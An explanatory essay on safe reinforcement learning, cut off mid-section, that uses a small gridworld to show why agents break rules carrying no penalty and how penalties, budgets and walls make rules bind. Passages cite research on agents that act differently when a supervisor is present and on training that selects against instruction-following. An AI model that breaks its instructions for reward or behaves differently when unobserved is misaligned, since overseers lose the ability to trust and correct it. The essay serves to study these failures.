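# Soft constraints in reinforcement learning: why agents break rules that carry no penalty, and how to make the rules hold

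## What a reinforcement learning agent optimises, and how a rule can be soft or hard

Reinforcement learning is a branch of machine learning in which a program, the agent, learns by trial and error how to act. The agent takes an action, its surroundings change, and it receives a number, the reward. Training adjusts the agent's behaviour to maximise the total reward. Engineers have applied the method to games, robots, the cooling of data centres and the fine-tuning of large language models.

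Most real tasks come with rules as well as a goal. A warehouse robot should fetch the parcel and keep out of the aisle where people are working. Researchers call these rules constraints and divide them into hard ones, which the agent cannot break, and soft ones, which it can. The subfield that studies them is called safe reinforcement learning.

Designers can agree on a written rule and still leave it out of everything that training optimises. Training then tends to produce an agent that breaks the rule whenever doing so increases its reward. Explaining why requires precise terms for what the agent optimises and for how a rule can be included in that objective or left out of it.

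### The agent's problem on a small grid

The standard mathematical description of the agent's situation is the Markov decision process (MDP). A grid of three rows and five columns is enough to show all of its parts:

```
.  .  .  .  .
S  .  X  .  G
.  .  .  .  .
```

S is the start, G the goal and X a marked cell that the agent should stay out of.

The *state* is everything about the present situation that affects what happens next. On this grid it is the cell the agent stands in, so there are fifteen states. The *actions* are the four moves up, down, left and right. The *transition* function gives the next state for each state and action. Here a move always takes the agent one cell in the chosen direction, unless the outer edge blocks it and the agent stays in place. In other problems the function gives probabilities, because a wheel may slip or a gust may push a drone sideways. The *reward*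 is −1 for every move, plus 50 for the move that reaches the goal. Reaching the goal ends the *episode*, which is one run of the task from start to finish.

The *return* is the total reward over an episode. Many problems discount later rewards by multiplying a reward that arrives $t$ steps into the episode by $\gamma^t$, where $\gamma$ is between 0 and 1. The grid has no discounting.

The goal lies four columns to the right of the start, and each move changes the column by at most one, so every route takes at least four moves and only the straight one takes exactly four. Its return is −4 + 50 = 46, and its second move enters the marked cell. A route that avoids the marked cell has to cross the third column in the top or bottom row. This adds one move out of the middle row and one back, so the shortest such routes take six moves and have a return of −6 + 50 = 44. There are eight of them, because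 the agent can go above or below the marked cell, leave the middle row in either of the first two columns, and rejoin it in either of the last two.

A *policy* is the agent's rule for choosing an action in each state. If the policy is random, $\pi(a \mid s)$ is the probability of choosing action $a$ in state $s$. An *optimal policy* is one with the highest expected return. On the grid, we can find it by working backwards from the goal. A cell $d$ moves from the goal is worth 50 − $d$ to an agent that acts optimally from that cell. In the cell just left of the marked one, moving right is worth −1 + 48 = 47 and moving up is worth −1 + 46 = 45, so the optimal policy goes right, into the marked cell. A learning agent has to estimate these values, or something equivalent, over many episodes, but its target is the same, and the mark on the centre cell does not affect it.

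### Four places to put the rule

A designer who wants the agent to stay out of the marked cell can put that rule in four places.

The easiest place to put a rule is the task description, as a line in the specification, a comment in the code or a coloured square on the map. This leaves the states, actions, transitions and rewards unchanged. The straight route still returns 46 and the detour 44, so the optimal policy still goes through the marked cell. *Learning Behavioral Soft Constraints from Demonstrations* (Glazier, Loreggia and colleagues, 2022) studies nearly the same situation on a larger grid, where each straight move has a reward of −4, each diagonal move −4√2, and reaching the goal +10. The paper compares a "nominal" problem, which has no constraints, with a version of the same grid that penalises certain cells, moves and colours. The best path differs between the two. The paper aims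 to recover the missing constraints by watching agents that follow them, which is useful only because the nominal problem does not contain them.

The rule can also go into the reward. A *penalty* is an amount that the designer subtracts from the reward for each violation. With a penalty of 10 per entry, the straight route returns 36 and the detour becomes the best choice. With a penalty of 1, the straight route returns 45 and remains the best choice. In both cases the agent can still enter every cell, and the penalty changes only the returns.

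A designer who would rather not mix the rule into the reward can count violations separately. A *cost* is a second number, for instance 1 for each entry into the marked cell, and a *budget* $d$ is the largest expected total cost that the designer accepts. The task is then to find the policy with the highest return among those that stay within the budget:

$$\max_{\pi}\; \mathbb{E}_{\pi}\Big[\sum_{t}\gamma^{t} r_t\Big] \quad \text{subject to} \quad \mathbb{E}_{\pi}\Big[\sum_{t}\gamma^{t} c_t\Big] \le d$$

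Here $r_t$ is the reward at step $t$, $c_t$ is the cost, and the expectation averages over all the runs the policy $\pi$ could produce. This is a *constrained Markov decision process* (CMDP). Wachi, Shen and Sui (2024), in *A Survey of Constraint Formulations in Safe Reinforcement Learning*, count it among the most popular formulations in the field. They attribute its popularity to the cost having the same mathematical form as the return, which allows much of the existing methodology to be reused. Algorithms commonly enforce the budget by adjusting a penalty weight during training.

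On the grid, a budget of 0.1 makes the best policy a random one. Any run that enters the marked cell returns at most 46, and any run that stays out returns at most 44. A policy that enters with probability $q$ therefore has an expected return of at most 44 + 2$q$ and an expected cost of at least $q$. The best expected return within the budget is 44.2, which the agent gets by going straight through the cell with probability 0.1 and around it otherwise. No fixed route within the budget does as well. The designer meant the agent to stay out of the cell, but the optimal policy for the stated problem uses the whole budget to enter it.

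Finally, the designer can build the rule into the world itself or into the agent's set of actions. Four moves lead into the marked cell, one from each neighbour. If the designer deletes those moves or fills the cell with a wall, the straight route no longer exists, and 44 is the best return any policy can reach. The outer edge of the grid already works this way. Deleting moves is enough only if moves always have their intended effect. In the experiments of Glazier and colleagues, a random move replaces the chosen one one time in ten. If the random move can go in any direction, an agent in the top row may land in the marked cell without choosing to. A wall would still keep it out. For such worlds, Glazier and colleagues attach the constraint to the transition that actually occurs, whereas earlier work only removed actions from the agent's list.

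### What "soft" means, and what it stands against

Authors use "soft constraint" for different placements of a rule, and one careful paper can call a formula soft while another calls the same formula hard.

In general optimisation, softness means a price. Schoen (2024), in *Constraints in linear optimization models*, starts from an ordinary limit, $\sum_j a_j x_j \le \beta$, which is hard because any solution that exceeds $\beta$ is out of the running. The soft version adds a surplus $y \ge 0$ to the limit and charges for it:

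$$\min\; \sum_j c_j x_j + K y \quad \text{subject to} \quad \sum_j a_j x_j \le \beta + y$$

The solution may now exceed the limit by $y$, with a penalty of $K$ per unit. For example, a factory with 40 hours of labour a week can use more, but it usually pays 50% extra for the overtime. The solution exceeds the limit only when doing so saves more elsewhere than the penalty adds.

*Balancing Constraints and Rewards with Meta-Gradient D4PG* (Calian, Mankowitz and colleagues, 2020) applies this meaning to reinforcement learning, citing Stephen Boyd and Lieven Vandenberghe's textbook *Convex Optimization*. A solution may violate a soft constraint, but doing so makes the objective worse. The definition is meant for violations that are undesirable but not disastrous, such as a machine using more energy than planned. *Provably Safe Reinforcement Learning* (2022) explains that because safety is part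 of the objective, the agent can try every action and visit every state during training, including unsafe ones. According to the same survey, most research on safe reinforcement learning treats safety in this way. This approach is practical because the agent learns about safety from experience and the designer doesn't need an explicit model of the environment.

Other papers call a limit soft because it applies to an average. *A Comprehensive Survey on Inverse Constrained Reinforcement Learning* (Liu, Xu and colleagues, 2024) uses the word for any CMDP whose budget exceeds the lowest cost a run could have, which is usually zero. Such a budget lets the agent visit a state whose cost is far above the budget, as long as it does so rarely enough. *Safe Learning in Robotics* (Brunke, Greeff and colleagues, 2021) takes a similar approach from control engineering and distinguishes three levels of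 safety. At the highest level the constraint holds at every time step, at the middle level it holds with a stated probability, and at the lowest level the system only encourages the agent to satisfy it. The lowest level includes both penalties and limits on expected cost. The paper adds that real systems mix the levels. For example, a limit on a motor's input is typically hard, while a limit on the robot's position is often soft.

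Calian and colleagues use the opposite label for the CMDP. They call its budget a hard constraint and use "soft" for their own method, which looks for a good trade-off between reward and violations when the budget can't be met. Both usages are defensible because they refer to different things. The CMDP's limit is hard in the sense that a solution whose average exceeds it does not count as a solution. But the rule a designer usually cares about concerns single events, such as an entry into a cell, and an agent can break that rule while keeping the average within the limit. Anyone who calls a constraint hard therefore also needs to specify which quantity it limits.

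A further family limits the probability of a violation. Wachi and colleagues call this a joint chance constraint: the probability that a run touches an unsafe state at any step must not exceed some threshold. Mestres, Gabbita and colleagues (2026), in *Towards Probabilistically Safe Reinforcement Learning*, write it with a safe set $C$ and a tolerance $\delta$:

$$\mathbb{P}\big(s_t \in C \text{ for every } t\big) \ge 1-\delta$$

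They consider this the natural form for many requirements in robotics, where an engineer wants the chance of a collision during an episode to stay below a given level. Brunke and colleagues instead apply the probability to each time step, which is a much weaker guarantee. If each of 100 steps is safe with probability 0.99, independently of the others, only about 37% of runs are safe throughout.

Two invented policies show how much these limits can differ. Each policy has ten runs, which represent its long-run behaviour, and every entry into a forbidden cell has a cost of 1.

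| | Policy A | Policy B |
|---|---|---|
| Entries in each of the ten runs | 1, 1, 1, 1, 1, 1, 1, 1, 1, 1 | 0, 0, 0, 0, 0, 0, 0, 0, 0, 10 |
| Average entries per run | 1 | 1 |
| Runs with at least one entry | 100% | 10% |
| Budget: average of at most 1 | within it | within it |
| At most 10% of runs with an entry | violates it | within it |
| No run with more than 1 entry | within it | violates it |
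| No entry on any run | violates it | violates it |

An average budget of 1 accepts both policies, including the run with ten entries. Whether that matters depends on the kind of harm an entry does. Ten scratches on a wall do the same damage whether they are made in one day or over ten, but the harm from ten excess doses of a drug depends on how they are spread out. The 10% limit on violating runs accepts policy B and rejects policy A because it counts violating runs regardless of how bad each one is. A cap on the total for every single run accepts policy A and rejects policy B. Wachi and colleagues list that cap as a separate formulation, in which the total cost must stay below a threshold with probability 1. It is a hard constraint on the total, but it still permits an entry. Only the last row of the table treats "stay out" itself as a hard constraint.

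*A Review On Safe Reinforcement Learning Using Lyapunov and Barrier Functions* (Kushwaha and Biron, 2025) draws the same distinction in general terms. A limit on expected cost is weaker than a requirement that holds at every step, and it differs from a limit on the probability of violation. Many CMDP algorithms guarantee nothing about any particular run. The review therefore ranks reward shaping, which adds safety terms to the reward, below CMDP methods, because reward shaping gives only soft safety while CMDP methods give safety on average. Filters that correct an unsafe action before the agent carries it out rank highest, provided a safe correction exists. On the simple balancing and flying tasks that several papers share, published violation rates are typically 1 to 10% for reward shaping and at or near zero for filters. Those figures come from different set-ups, and Kushwaha and Biron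 offer them as guidance rather than as a strict ranking.

A designer who wants to limit the probability of violation can still do it with a budget, at the price of some caution. A run with at least one entry adds at least 1 to the count of entries, so

$$\mathbb{P}(\text{any entry}) \le \mathbb{E}[\text{number of entries}].$$

An undiscounted budget of 0.1 expected entries thus guarantees that at most one run in ten contains a violation. Wachi and colleagues describe this inequality as a way to avoid solving the joint chance constraint directly, which is difficult. The converse does not hold. Policy B violates the rule on only 10% of runs but averages one entry per run, so a budget of 0.1 would reject it although the 10% limit accepts it. Mestres and colleagues likewise note that a suitable cost function can imply the probability constraint, although the two formulations are not equivalent.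 Discounting also makes the budget harder to interpret, since with $\gamma$ = 0.9 a violation on step 20 counts for only about 0.12 of a violation at the start.

### What a budget of zero implies

If no cost is ever negative, a budget of zero and a probability limit of zero permit exactly the same policies as an outright prohibition, because the average cost can be zero only if runs with a positive cost never occur. On the grid, the agent's best option under all three is the detour, with its 44. Glazier and colleagues define a hard constraint in a CMDP as a budget of zero, and Liu and colleagues do the same where the lowest possible cost is zero.

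Limiting the average cost to zero rules out every violation only if no cost can be negative. Suppose entering the marked cell costs 1, and the designer assigns a cost of −1 to each especially careful run. A policy could then enter the cell on every second run, be especially careful on the others, and still have an average cost of zero.

A budget of zero can also be impossible to meet. Suppose moves in the small grid sometimes slip at random. Every route to the goal crosses the third column, either through the marked cell or directly beside it, where a slip can push the agent in. Every policy that reaches the goal therefore has an expected cost above zero, so the problem as stated has no useful solution, even though some policies are more careful than others. Calian and colleagues observe that earlier constrained methods failed to find a permitted policy in some of their test domains, whether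 because of noise, approximation errors or limits that no policy could satisfy. This is a large part of their case for soft constraints, because a penalty still favours the more careful policy when perfect compliance is impossible.

A *hard constraint* is a rule that no permitted policy breaks on any run. A *soft constraint*, defined broadly enough to cover every usage above, is a rule that the agent can break, whatever penalty or budget applies.

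### Rules that are stated and absent

The wide sense of "soft" includes some rules that have no effect on which policy is optimal. A penalty can be 0, a budget can be so large that no policy would exceed it, and a tolerance $\delta$ can be 1, which accepts a violation on every run. In each case the rule is still written down, and the agent can still break it.

A *penalty-free constraint* is a rule that the designer has stated but not included in the reward, the action set or the optimisation problem. (A wall counts as a change to the action set because it takes away what a move would have done.) A rule is penalty-free if deleting it from the task description leaves the states, actions, transitions, rewards and set of permitted policies unchanged. On the example grid, "do not enter the marked cell" is penalty-free until someone adds a penalty, a limit or a wall to enforce it.

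Most definitions would not count a rule with no penalty as soft. In Brunke and colleagues' penalty version, the penalty must be zero only when the violation is zero, which rules out an unpenalised violation. Their lowest level of safety requires something to encourage compliance, so a constraint with no penalty does not meet even that level. *Provably Safe Reinforcement Learning* requires a soft constraint to appear in the objective. If $K$ is 0 in Schoen's formula, the surplus $y$ can grow without penalty until any solution satisfies the limit, so the best solution is the same as it would be without the limit.

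"Soft" is a misleading name for a penalty-free rule, even where it is technically correct, because it suggests some pressure to comply that a large enough reward can outweigh. Someone who reads that an agent "violated a soft constraint" may conclude that the agent weighed the rule against the reward and gave the rule too little weight. On the grid with the bare instruction, the agent only compared 46 with 44, and the rule affected neither number. Increasing a weak penalty can fix it, but a penalty-free rule first has to be made part of the problem the agent is solving.

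Such a rule is not binding. A constraint is *binding* when it changes which policy is best for the agent. On the grid, a penalty of 10 and a budget of zero are binding, but a penalty of 1 is not. Whether a constraint is binding is separate from whether it is hard or soft. If the designer walls off the top right corner instead of the centre, the constraint is fully hard, but the best policy is still the straight route, with its return of 46.

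In optimisation theory, an "active" constraint is easy to confuse with a binding one. Rosenberg's *Extreme Abridgement of Boyd and Vandenberghe's Convex Optimization* calls an inequality constraint active at a solution that sits exactly on the limit. Under suitable conditions, the constraint's Lagrange multiplier, roughly the rate at which the best achievable objective would improve if the limit were loosened, is zero unless the constraint is active. An active constraint need not be binding in the sense used for policies. If the wall in the corner is replaced with a budget of zero entries into that cell, the constraint is active for the straight route, which never enters the cell and so meets the budget exactly. The straight route is still the best policy when the constraint is removed.

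## Why a rule with no penalty does not bind

A constraint with no penalty never changes which policy is optimal, so it never binds. This follows almost directly from the definition of an optimal policy. Predicting what a trained agent will do also requires assuming that training brings the agent close to an optimal policy, and the serious disagreement is about that assumption.

### The argument, premise by premise

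The states, actions, transitions and rewards of a Markov decision process, together with any discount factor $\gamma$, fix how much each action is worth. Write $Q^*(s,a)$ for the expected return of an agent that takes action $a$ in state $s$ and acts optimally from then on. These values satisfy the Bellman optimality equation:

$$Q^*(s,a)=\sum_{s'}P(s'\mid s,a)\Big[R(s,a,s')+\gamma\max_{a'}Q^*(s',a')\Big]$$

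Here $P(s'\mid s,a)$ is the probability that action $a$ leads from state $s$ to state $s'$, and $R(s,a,s')$ is the reward for that move. On the grid, $\gamma$ is 1, and the sum has a single term because each move has only one possible outcome.

*Partial Identifiability and Misspecification in Inverse Reinforcement Learning* (2024) states that a policy is optimal if and only if it takes only actions with the highest $Q^*$ in each state. A problem can have many optimal policies. *Learning in complex action spaces without policy gradients* (2024) notes that they all have the same values and differ only in how they choose between tied actions.

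The argument then runs as follows:

1. The actions, transitions, rewards and discount factor determine $Q^*$, and $Q^*$ determines which policies are optimal.
2. A penalty-free constraint changes none of these, and it does not narrow the set of permitted policies either.
3. The problem therefore has the same optimal policies with the rule as without it.
4. Training pushes the agent towards an optimal policy.
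5. Training therefore favours keeping the rule only where the optimal policies of the rule-free problem already keep it.

The first three lines are mathematics and definitions. If adding a rule changes the optimal policies, the rule was not penalty-free, perhaps because someone also edited the reward. The fourth line is an empirical claim about learning algorithms, so it can be false.

*AI Safety Gridworlds* (Leike, Martic and colleagues, 2017) presents a set of small test worlds built around the same gap. Their default rewards are the same as on the grid here. Each world also has a "performance function" that measures what the designers want, which the agent never observes. The paper calls it a specification problem when the reward function and the performance function differ. A rule with no penalty is a simple case, since it appears in the performance function but not in the reward function.

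### Three positions for the marked cell

The agent's predicted behavior depends on where the marked cell lies. For each of three grid layouts, the table compares the best route that keeps the rule with the best route that breaks it.

| Marked cell | Best return, keeping the rule | Best return, breaking it | Optimal policies |
|---|---|---|---|
| On the only shortest route | 44 | 46 | All break the rule |
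| On some of the shortest routes | 45 | 45 | Some break it, some keep it |
| On none of the shortest routes | 46 | 44 | All keep it |

The top row is the original grid. An agent that goes around the marked cell earns 2 less reward per run than one that crosses it, so training that works as intended will teach the agent to stop going around.

For the middle row, move the goal to the top right corner:

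```
.  .  .  .  G
S  .  X  .  .
.  .  .  .  .
```

Every shortest route now has four moves to the right and one move up, for a return of 45. The move up can come in any of the five columns, which gives five routes. An agent that goes up in the first or second column passes above the marked cell, but one that goes up later enters it. Three of the five routes therefore break the rule, with no effect on the return.

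How often an optimal agent breaks the rule here depends only on how it chooses among routes with equal returns. If it picks one of the five routes uniformly at random, it enters the marked cell on 60% of runs. Some methods come close to this. The overview *Reinforcement Learning* (2024) describes one that treats control as probabilistic inference. When moves are deterministic, it weights each route in proportion to the exponential of its total reward, so routes with equal returns get equal weight. Longer routes get some weight too, but their share vanishes as the designer scales up the rewards. Levine (2018) states in *Reinforcement Learning and Control as Probabilistic Inference* that maximum entropy reinforcement learning, which favours randomness as well as reward, is equivalent to exact inference of this kind when the dynamics are deterministic. When the longer routes' share is negligible,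 such an agent goes up from the start one time in five, because only one of the five routes begins that way, and goes up from the second column one time in four. It therefore reaches the marked cell with probability 4/5 × 3/4 = 3/5.

An agent can instead break ties by flipping a fair coin. *Bayesian learning of the optimal action-value function in a Markov decision process* (2025) mentions choosing at random among the actions that appear optimal as a simple default. Up and right tie at the start and again in the second column. The agent enters the marked cell only if it goes right both times, so it breaks the rule on 25% of runs.

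Many programs break ties by taking the first tied action in the list instead of choosing at random. If the programmer listed the moves as up, down, left, right, the agent goes up at once and never enters the marked cell. Leike and colleagues list theirs as left, right, up, down. An agent that takes the first tied action in that order keeps going right until the last column and breaks the rule on every run. *Issues with Value-Based Multi-objective Reinforcement Learning* (2024) reports the same effect in its experiments. An agent that favoured lower-numbered actions mostly settled on one of two optimal policies, while an agent that favoured higher-numbered actions mostly settled on the other.

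Jan Leike's thesis *Nonparametric General Reinforcement Learning* (2016) calls the choice between tied actions "irrelevant", and it is irrelevant to return. All of these agents collect a return of 45, but their violation rates are 60%, 25%, 0% and 100%. Measuring one of those rates would reveal nothing about how much weight the agent gives to the rule. *Partial Identifiability and Misspecification in Inverse Reinforcement Learning* makes the general point that an optimal policy's exact probabilities for tied actions normally carry no information about the reward function.

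Real agents work from estimated values, and small errors can settle a tie. *Poisson Tangent Limits and Critical Policy Switching for Sampled Bellman Operators* (2026) studies agents that choose the best action from a finite random pool of candidates. It proves that, if the optimal actions are isolated points, an exact tie resolves in the limit to a random optimal action, with probabilities that depend on the local geometry around each action and on future costs. With neural networks, the choice may also change during training. In *The Phenomenon of Policy Churn*, Schaul, Barreto and colleagues (2022) tracked the action with the highest estimated value in agents learning Atari games. In a typical run, a single training update changed that action in about 10% of states. In Pong, the figure was still about 5% late in training, when the score had stopped improving. Switches were less common where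 the gap between the best action and the rest was larger. Most were not between equivalent actions, so ties are not the main cause. Still, an agent of this type on the tied grid could follow the rule after one update and break it after the next, with no change in its return.

For the bottom row of the table, put the goal back and move the mark to the top row:

```
.  .  X  .  .
S  .  .  .  G
.  .  .  .  .
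```

The straight route returns 46 and never touches the marked cell. The best route through the marked cell takes six moves and returns 44. An inspector could watch a thousand runs without seeing a violation, even though the rule has no effect on the agent. If the start and goal are moved up one row, the straight route runs through the marked cell and the detour through the middle row takes two extra moves, so an agent trained on the new layout breaks the rule every time. If the start and goal stay in their original positions and a crate blocks the centre cell instead, eight routes tie at six moves each. The four that pass above the crate cross the marked cell, so an agent that flips a fair coin between tied moves breaks the rule on half its runs.

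The agent can also break the rule in the same layout. If a slip pushes it into the second cell of the top row, going right into the marked cell and going back down are equally good.

Compliance of this sort is hard to distinguish from compliance by an agent that has learned the rule. An agent that has learned "go right" and an agent that has learned "go right, but around marked cells" make the same four moves throughout training. *Clarifying the role of the behavioral selection model* states that, for AI systems generally, similar or identical behaviour in training can lead to radically different outcomes in deployment, depending on what motivated it. To find out which agent they have, designers need to test it on a layout where following the rule reduces its reward.

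### Indifference is enough

An agent that repeatedly breaks a rule may be indifferent to the rule rather than prefer breaking it. On the original grid, the agent takes the straight route only because that route is short. It takes the same route when the mark is erased or moved to another cell.

An agent that preferred violations would go out of its way to break the rule. For example, if entering the marked cell earned a one-off bonus of 3 and the mark were in the top row, the best route through it would return 47, so the agent would leave the straight route, which returns 46. A rule with no penalty does not create this preference, because the reward does not depend on the mark.

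Leike and colleagues call this "indifference." Their example, which they credit to earlier work by Dario Amodei and colleagues, is a robot that has to move a box across a room with a vase in its path. An objective that covers only the box implicitly expresses indifference to the vase, so the robot can break the vase simply because it is in the way.

When breaking a rule carries no penalty, any other difference between the routes, however slight, determines whether the agent breaks it. If the reward for each move on the original grid were -0.01 instead of -1, the straight route would return 49.96 and the detour 49.94, and every optimal policy would still go through the marked cell. A novelty bonus could also change the choice, in either direction. On the tied layout, any penalty above zero for entering the marked cell would make every optimal policy avoid it.

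The three layouts are also not equally likely in practice, because people seldom forbid something that nobody has a reason to do. A "no entry" sign, for example, usually hangs at a short cut. A stated rule will therefore often resemble the original grid, where the agent gains by breaking the rule.

### The agent can see the mark

The agent can observe the mark on the map, but observing it gives the agent no reason to act on it.

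Everitt, Carey and colleagues (2021), in *Agent Incentives*, work this out with causal influence diagrams, graphs that show how an agent's observations, its decision and its utility affect one another. They call an observation material if taking it away would lower the highest expected utility the agent can reach. An observation $X$ cannot be material if it satisfies

$$X \perp U \mid \text{(the decision and the other observations)}$$

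where $U$ is the part of the utility that the decision can affect, and $\perp$ means that the graph leaves no open path of influence or information between the two. In other words, once the agent knows everything else it observes and what it is about to do, $X$ says nothing more about the outcome. Their example is a model that predicts students' university grades. In their hypothetical university, the student's high school affects the grade and gender does not. The model therefore has an incentive to use the school and none to use gender, even with both in front of it. An earlier version of the work, *Understanding Agent Incentives using Causal Influence Diagrams. Part I* (2019), has a plainer formulation: what matters is whether an observation carries information about a utility that the agent can influence.

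The framework handles a single decision, which Everitt and colleagues consider adequate for choosing a policy in an MDP. On the grid, the agent's position and move determine the next cell and the reward. The cell's colour adds no further information, so an agent that can't see colours can do as well as one that can.

An optimal policy may still react to the colour. In the tied layout, a policy can be optimal whether it avoids or enters marked cells when doing so doesn't reduce its return. Everitt and colleagues say a response incentive exists only when *all* optimal policies respond to a variable, so there is none here, because some optimal policies ignore the colour.

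The reply is limited by the phrase "the other observations", because an agent that doesn't know its own position could use the mark as a landmark. On the original grid the marked cell is halfway to the goal, so the agent would benefit from heading for it. If marked floors also tended to be slippery, the agent would have a reason to avoid them. In both cases the mark affects behaviour because it predicts reward, and whether the agent obeys the rule depends on what the mark predicts.

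In one of the *AI Safety Gridworlds* environments, the reward does depend on an observation. The agent can see whether a supervisor is present, and stepping on a certain tile brings a punishment only when one is. This gives the agent a reason to check for the supervisor, but the designers wanted it to behave the same way whether or not anyone was watching.

### Trained agents need not be optimal

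A broader objection is that we can't infer how trained policies behave from how optimal ones do. Alex Turner (2022) argues in *Reward is not the optimization target* that people misunderstand what reward does. During training, reward strengthens whatever computations led to it, which Turner describes as a process that "chisels cognitive grooves into an agent". A robot rewarded for putting away rubbish develops routines for spotting and grabbing rubbish, but it won't necessarily come to value the reward itself. A later note limits the essay to model-free policy gradient methods, which adjust the policy directly and don't plan with a model of the world.

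Turner also argues that the theorems that seem to guarantee an optimal policy do not apply to agents in the real world. The theorems assume that the agent explores enough to learn what every action leads to, but a real-world agent that tried every action would soon destroy itself.

Turner's main claim, about what a trained agent values, remains in dispute. *When is reward ever the optimization target?* (2024) reports the writer gwern's reply that reward is the optimisation target for a broad range of algorithms, and Redwood Research's *Fitness-Seekers* (2026) calls reward-seeking a natural hypothesis because it is such a simple goal. The dispute does not affect the argument about rules, because on the grid an agent that values reward and an agent that only values reaching the goal quickly both go straight through the marked cell. This fits Turner's own account of selection, in which training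 that selects for reward selects equally for whatever reliably goes along with reward. On the original grid, entering the marked cell goes along with the highest reward.

A trained agent may still keep a rule that no optimal policy keeps, because it has never tried breaking it. Suppose the agent first trains on the grid with a wall in the centre and learns to go around it. Someone then replaces the wall with a mark. As long as the agent never tries the straight route, it never collects the 46, so it keeps going around.

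A small calculation shows how fragile the habit is. Let the agent take the straight route with probability $p$ and a shortest detour otherwise, so that its expected return is $J = 46p + 44(1-p) = 44 + 2p$. Policy gradient methods commonly control such a probability through a parameter $\theta$, with $p = 1/(1+e^{-\theta})$, and adjust $\theta$ in the direction that raises $J$:

$$\frac{dJ}{d\theta} = 2\,p\,(1-p)$$

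This is positive whenever $p$ is strictly between 0 and 1, so every update makes the violation more likely. But the gradient is tiny when $p$ is tiny. If the parameter follows this gradient exactly, an agent that starts with a 0.1% chance of breaking the rule takes about nine times as long to reach 50% as one that starts at 1%. A strong habit of obeying the rule can therefore last through a short training run, but not a long one. The random moves that many algorithms add for exploration will produce the first violations.

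An agent's habits are more likely to survive training when several policies tie for the highest reward. In *RL's Razor*, Shenfeld, Pari and Agrawal (2025) prove that when the reward is either 0 or 1, policy gradient training converges, under suitable regularity conditions, to the optimal policy closest to the starting one. They measure closeness by the Kullback–Leibler divergence, a standard measure of how much one probability distribution differs from another. In the simplest case, the agent stops doing what fails and keeps the relative frequencies of everything that succeeds.

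In the tied layout, let any five-move route earn a reward of 1 and anything longer earn 0. Suppose the untrained agent takes a short route around the marked cell on 19% of runs, a short route through it on 1%, and a longer route on the other 80%. By the theorem, training eliminates the longer routes but keeps the 19-to-1 ratio between the short ones, so the trained agent breaks the rule on 5% of runs. On the original grid, if only the four-move route earns the reward, the trained agent breaks the rule on every run. Every optimal policy there goes through the marked cell, including the one closest to the starting policy. The starting probabilities don't change this, provided the untrained agent sometimes took the straight route.

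Shenfeld and colleagues also trained a small language model, Qwen 2.5 3B, on mathematics, science questions and tool use, rewarding only success and including no explicit term to hold it near its starting point. Its scores on unrelated benchmarks hardly changed, while supervised fine-tuning on the same tasks taught new skills but weakened old ones. This suggests that training preserves much of the behaviour that does not affect the reward. But the experiments measured skills, and giving up the old behaviour never earned the model more reward. They support the hopeful view of ties, where following and breaking a rule earn the same reward, but provide little evidence about rules that reduce the reward when followed.

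*The behavioral selection model for predicting AI motivations* (2025) reaches a conclusion about those rules close to the one here, while accepting Turner's view that reward strengthens or weakens patterns inside the agent. If developers want an AI system to follow instructions, but disobeying them can earn more reward in training, selection works against the motivation the developers intended. The essay also concedes that many current models probably finish training without picking up various exploits that the reward favours in theory, because they never came across them.

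This concession matters most for language models, which begin reinforcement learning with habits from their earlier training on text. Following a plainly stated instruction can be one of those habits, so a language model told to stay out of the marked cell may well do so with no penalty at all. Anthropic's *persona selection model* (2026) traces such behaviour to pretraining, in which a model learns to simulate characters. Later training refines one of these characters into the assistant. Anthropic is unsure how long this description will hold. Training after pretraining grew substantially during 2025, and the company suggests that models with longer and more intensive training of this kind may behave less like the characters they started from. A habit of obeying unpenalised rules would then have to persist through more and more training on tasks where breaking them increases reward.

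## Intrinsic motivation and exploration: what else draws an agent in or keeps it out

Engineers often supplement the task reward with a second reward that the agent computes from its own experience, such as a bonus for reaching a state it has rarely visited. Many training methods also make the agent try some actions at random. Either can lead an agent into a marked cell that the task gave it no reason to enter. This kind of second reward can also discourage an agent from doing damage that nobody thought to forbid.

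### Rewards that the agent generates for itself

*Intrinsic motivation*, in reinforcement learning, is reward that the agent generates for itself in addition to the task reward. Psychologists use the term for the satisfaction people take in doing something for its own sake, and *Five Properties of Specific Curiosity You Didn't Know Curious Machines Should Have* (2022) points out that the computational usage differs. For a program it is only another number in the training signal. One simple kind is a novelty bonus:

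$$r_t = r_t^{\text{task}} + \frac{\beta}{\sqrt{n(s_t)}}$$

Here $n(s_t)$ is the number of times the agent has visited the current state, including this visit, and $\beta$ sets the size of the bonus. The first visit adds $\beta$ and the hundredth adds $\beta/10$. *On Efficient Bayesian Exploration in Model-Based Reinforcement Learning* (2025) stresses that such a bonus changes the reward function, and therefore the decision problem. The bonus should fade to zero once the agent understands its surroundings.

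Novelty bonuses reward learning about the environment. The overview *Reinforcement Learning* contrasts them with rewards that focus on control. *Empowerment* is a measure of control: how far the agent's choice of action determines what happens next. Belikov (2026), in *Intrinsic Motivation in Reinforcement Learning*, defines it for a state $s$ as

$$\mathcal{E}(s)=\max_{p(a\mid s)} I(A;S'\mid S=s)$$

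where $A$ is the action, $S'$ the next state and $I$ their mutual information, the number of bits that one reveals about the other. The maximum runs over all ways of choosing the action at random. If moves never fail, empowerment is the base-2 logarithm of the number of different states that one move can lead to. From the centre of the small grid, four moves lead to four cells, which gives 2 bits. In a corner, two of the moves hit the edge and leave the agent in place, so there are three outcomes and about 1.58 bits. Every other cell scores 2 bits, except the goal, where the episode ends. An agent with a reward for empowerment would have a reason to avoid corners, but none to treat the marked cell differently from its neighbours.

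That changes if the forbidden place contains something to control. Belikov warns that such an agent can get stuck flipping a switch with many settings, because it is easy to manipulate and gives immediate, predictable feedback. A switch like that in the marked cell would give the agent a reason to go in and stay.

### Having no drive and having no aversion

"The agent has no intrinsic motivation concerning the marked cell" can mean that the agent has no drive to enter the cell or no aversion to entering it. Let $b$ be the intrinsic reward for entering, positive for a drive and negative for an aversion. On the original grid, the straight route returns 46 + $b$ and the detour returns 44, so the agent enters whenever $b$ is above −2. An agent with no drive ($b$ = 0) still enters because the cell lies on the best route, and so does an agent with a mild aversion, such as $b$ = −1.

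The important factor on this grid is the lack of an aversion worth more than 2. If the designer has not given the agent a reason to go round, the reason has to come from the agent itself.

With the mark in the top row, the agent enters only if $b$ exceeds 2, so without a drive it stays out. A developer who says the agent "has no reason to go in there" may therefore be right about cells off the agent's path but wrong about cells on it.

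### How a novelty bonus leads to violations

A novelty bonus can supply the missing drive. Keep the mark in the top row, and suppose the agent knows every other cell so well that their bonuses are negligible. Suppose also that it can collect the bonus for the marked cell only once per run. On the $n$th run that enters the cell, the return is 44 + $\beta/\sqrt{n}$, which beats the straight route's 46 as long as

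$$\beta > 2\sqrt{n}.$$

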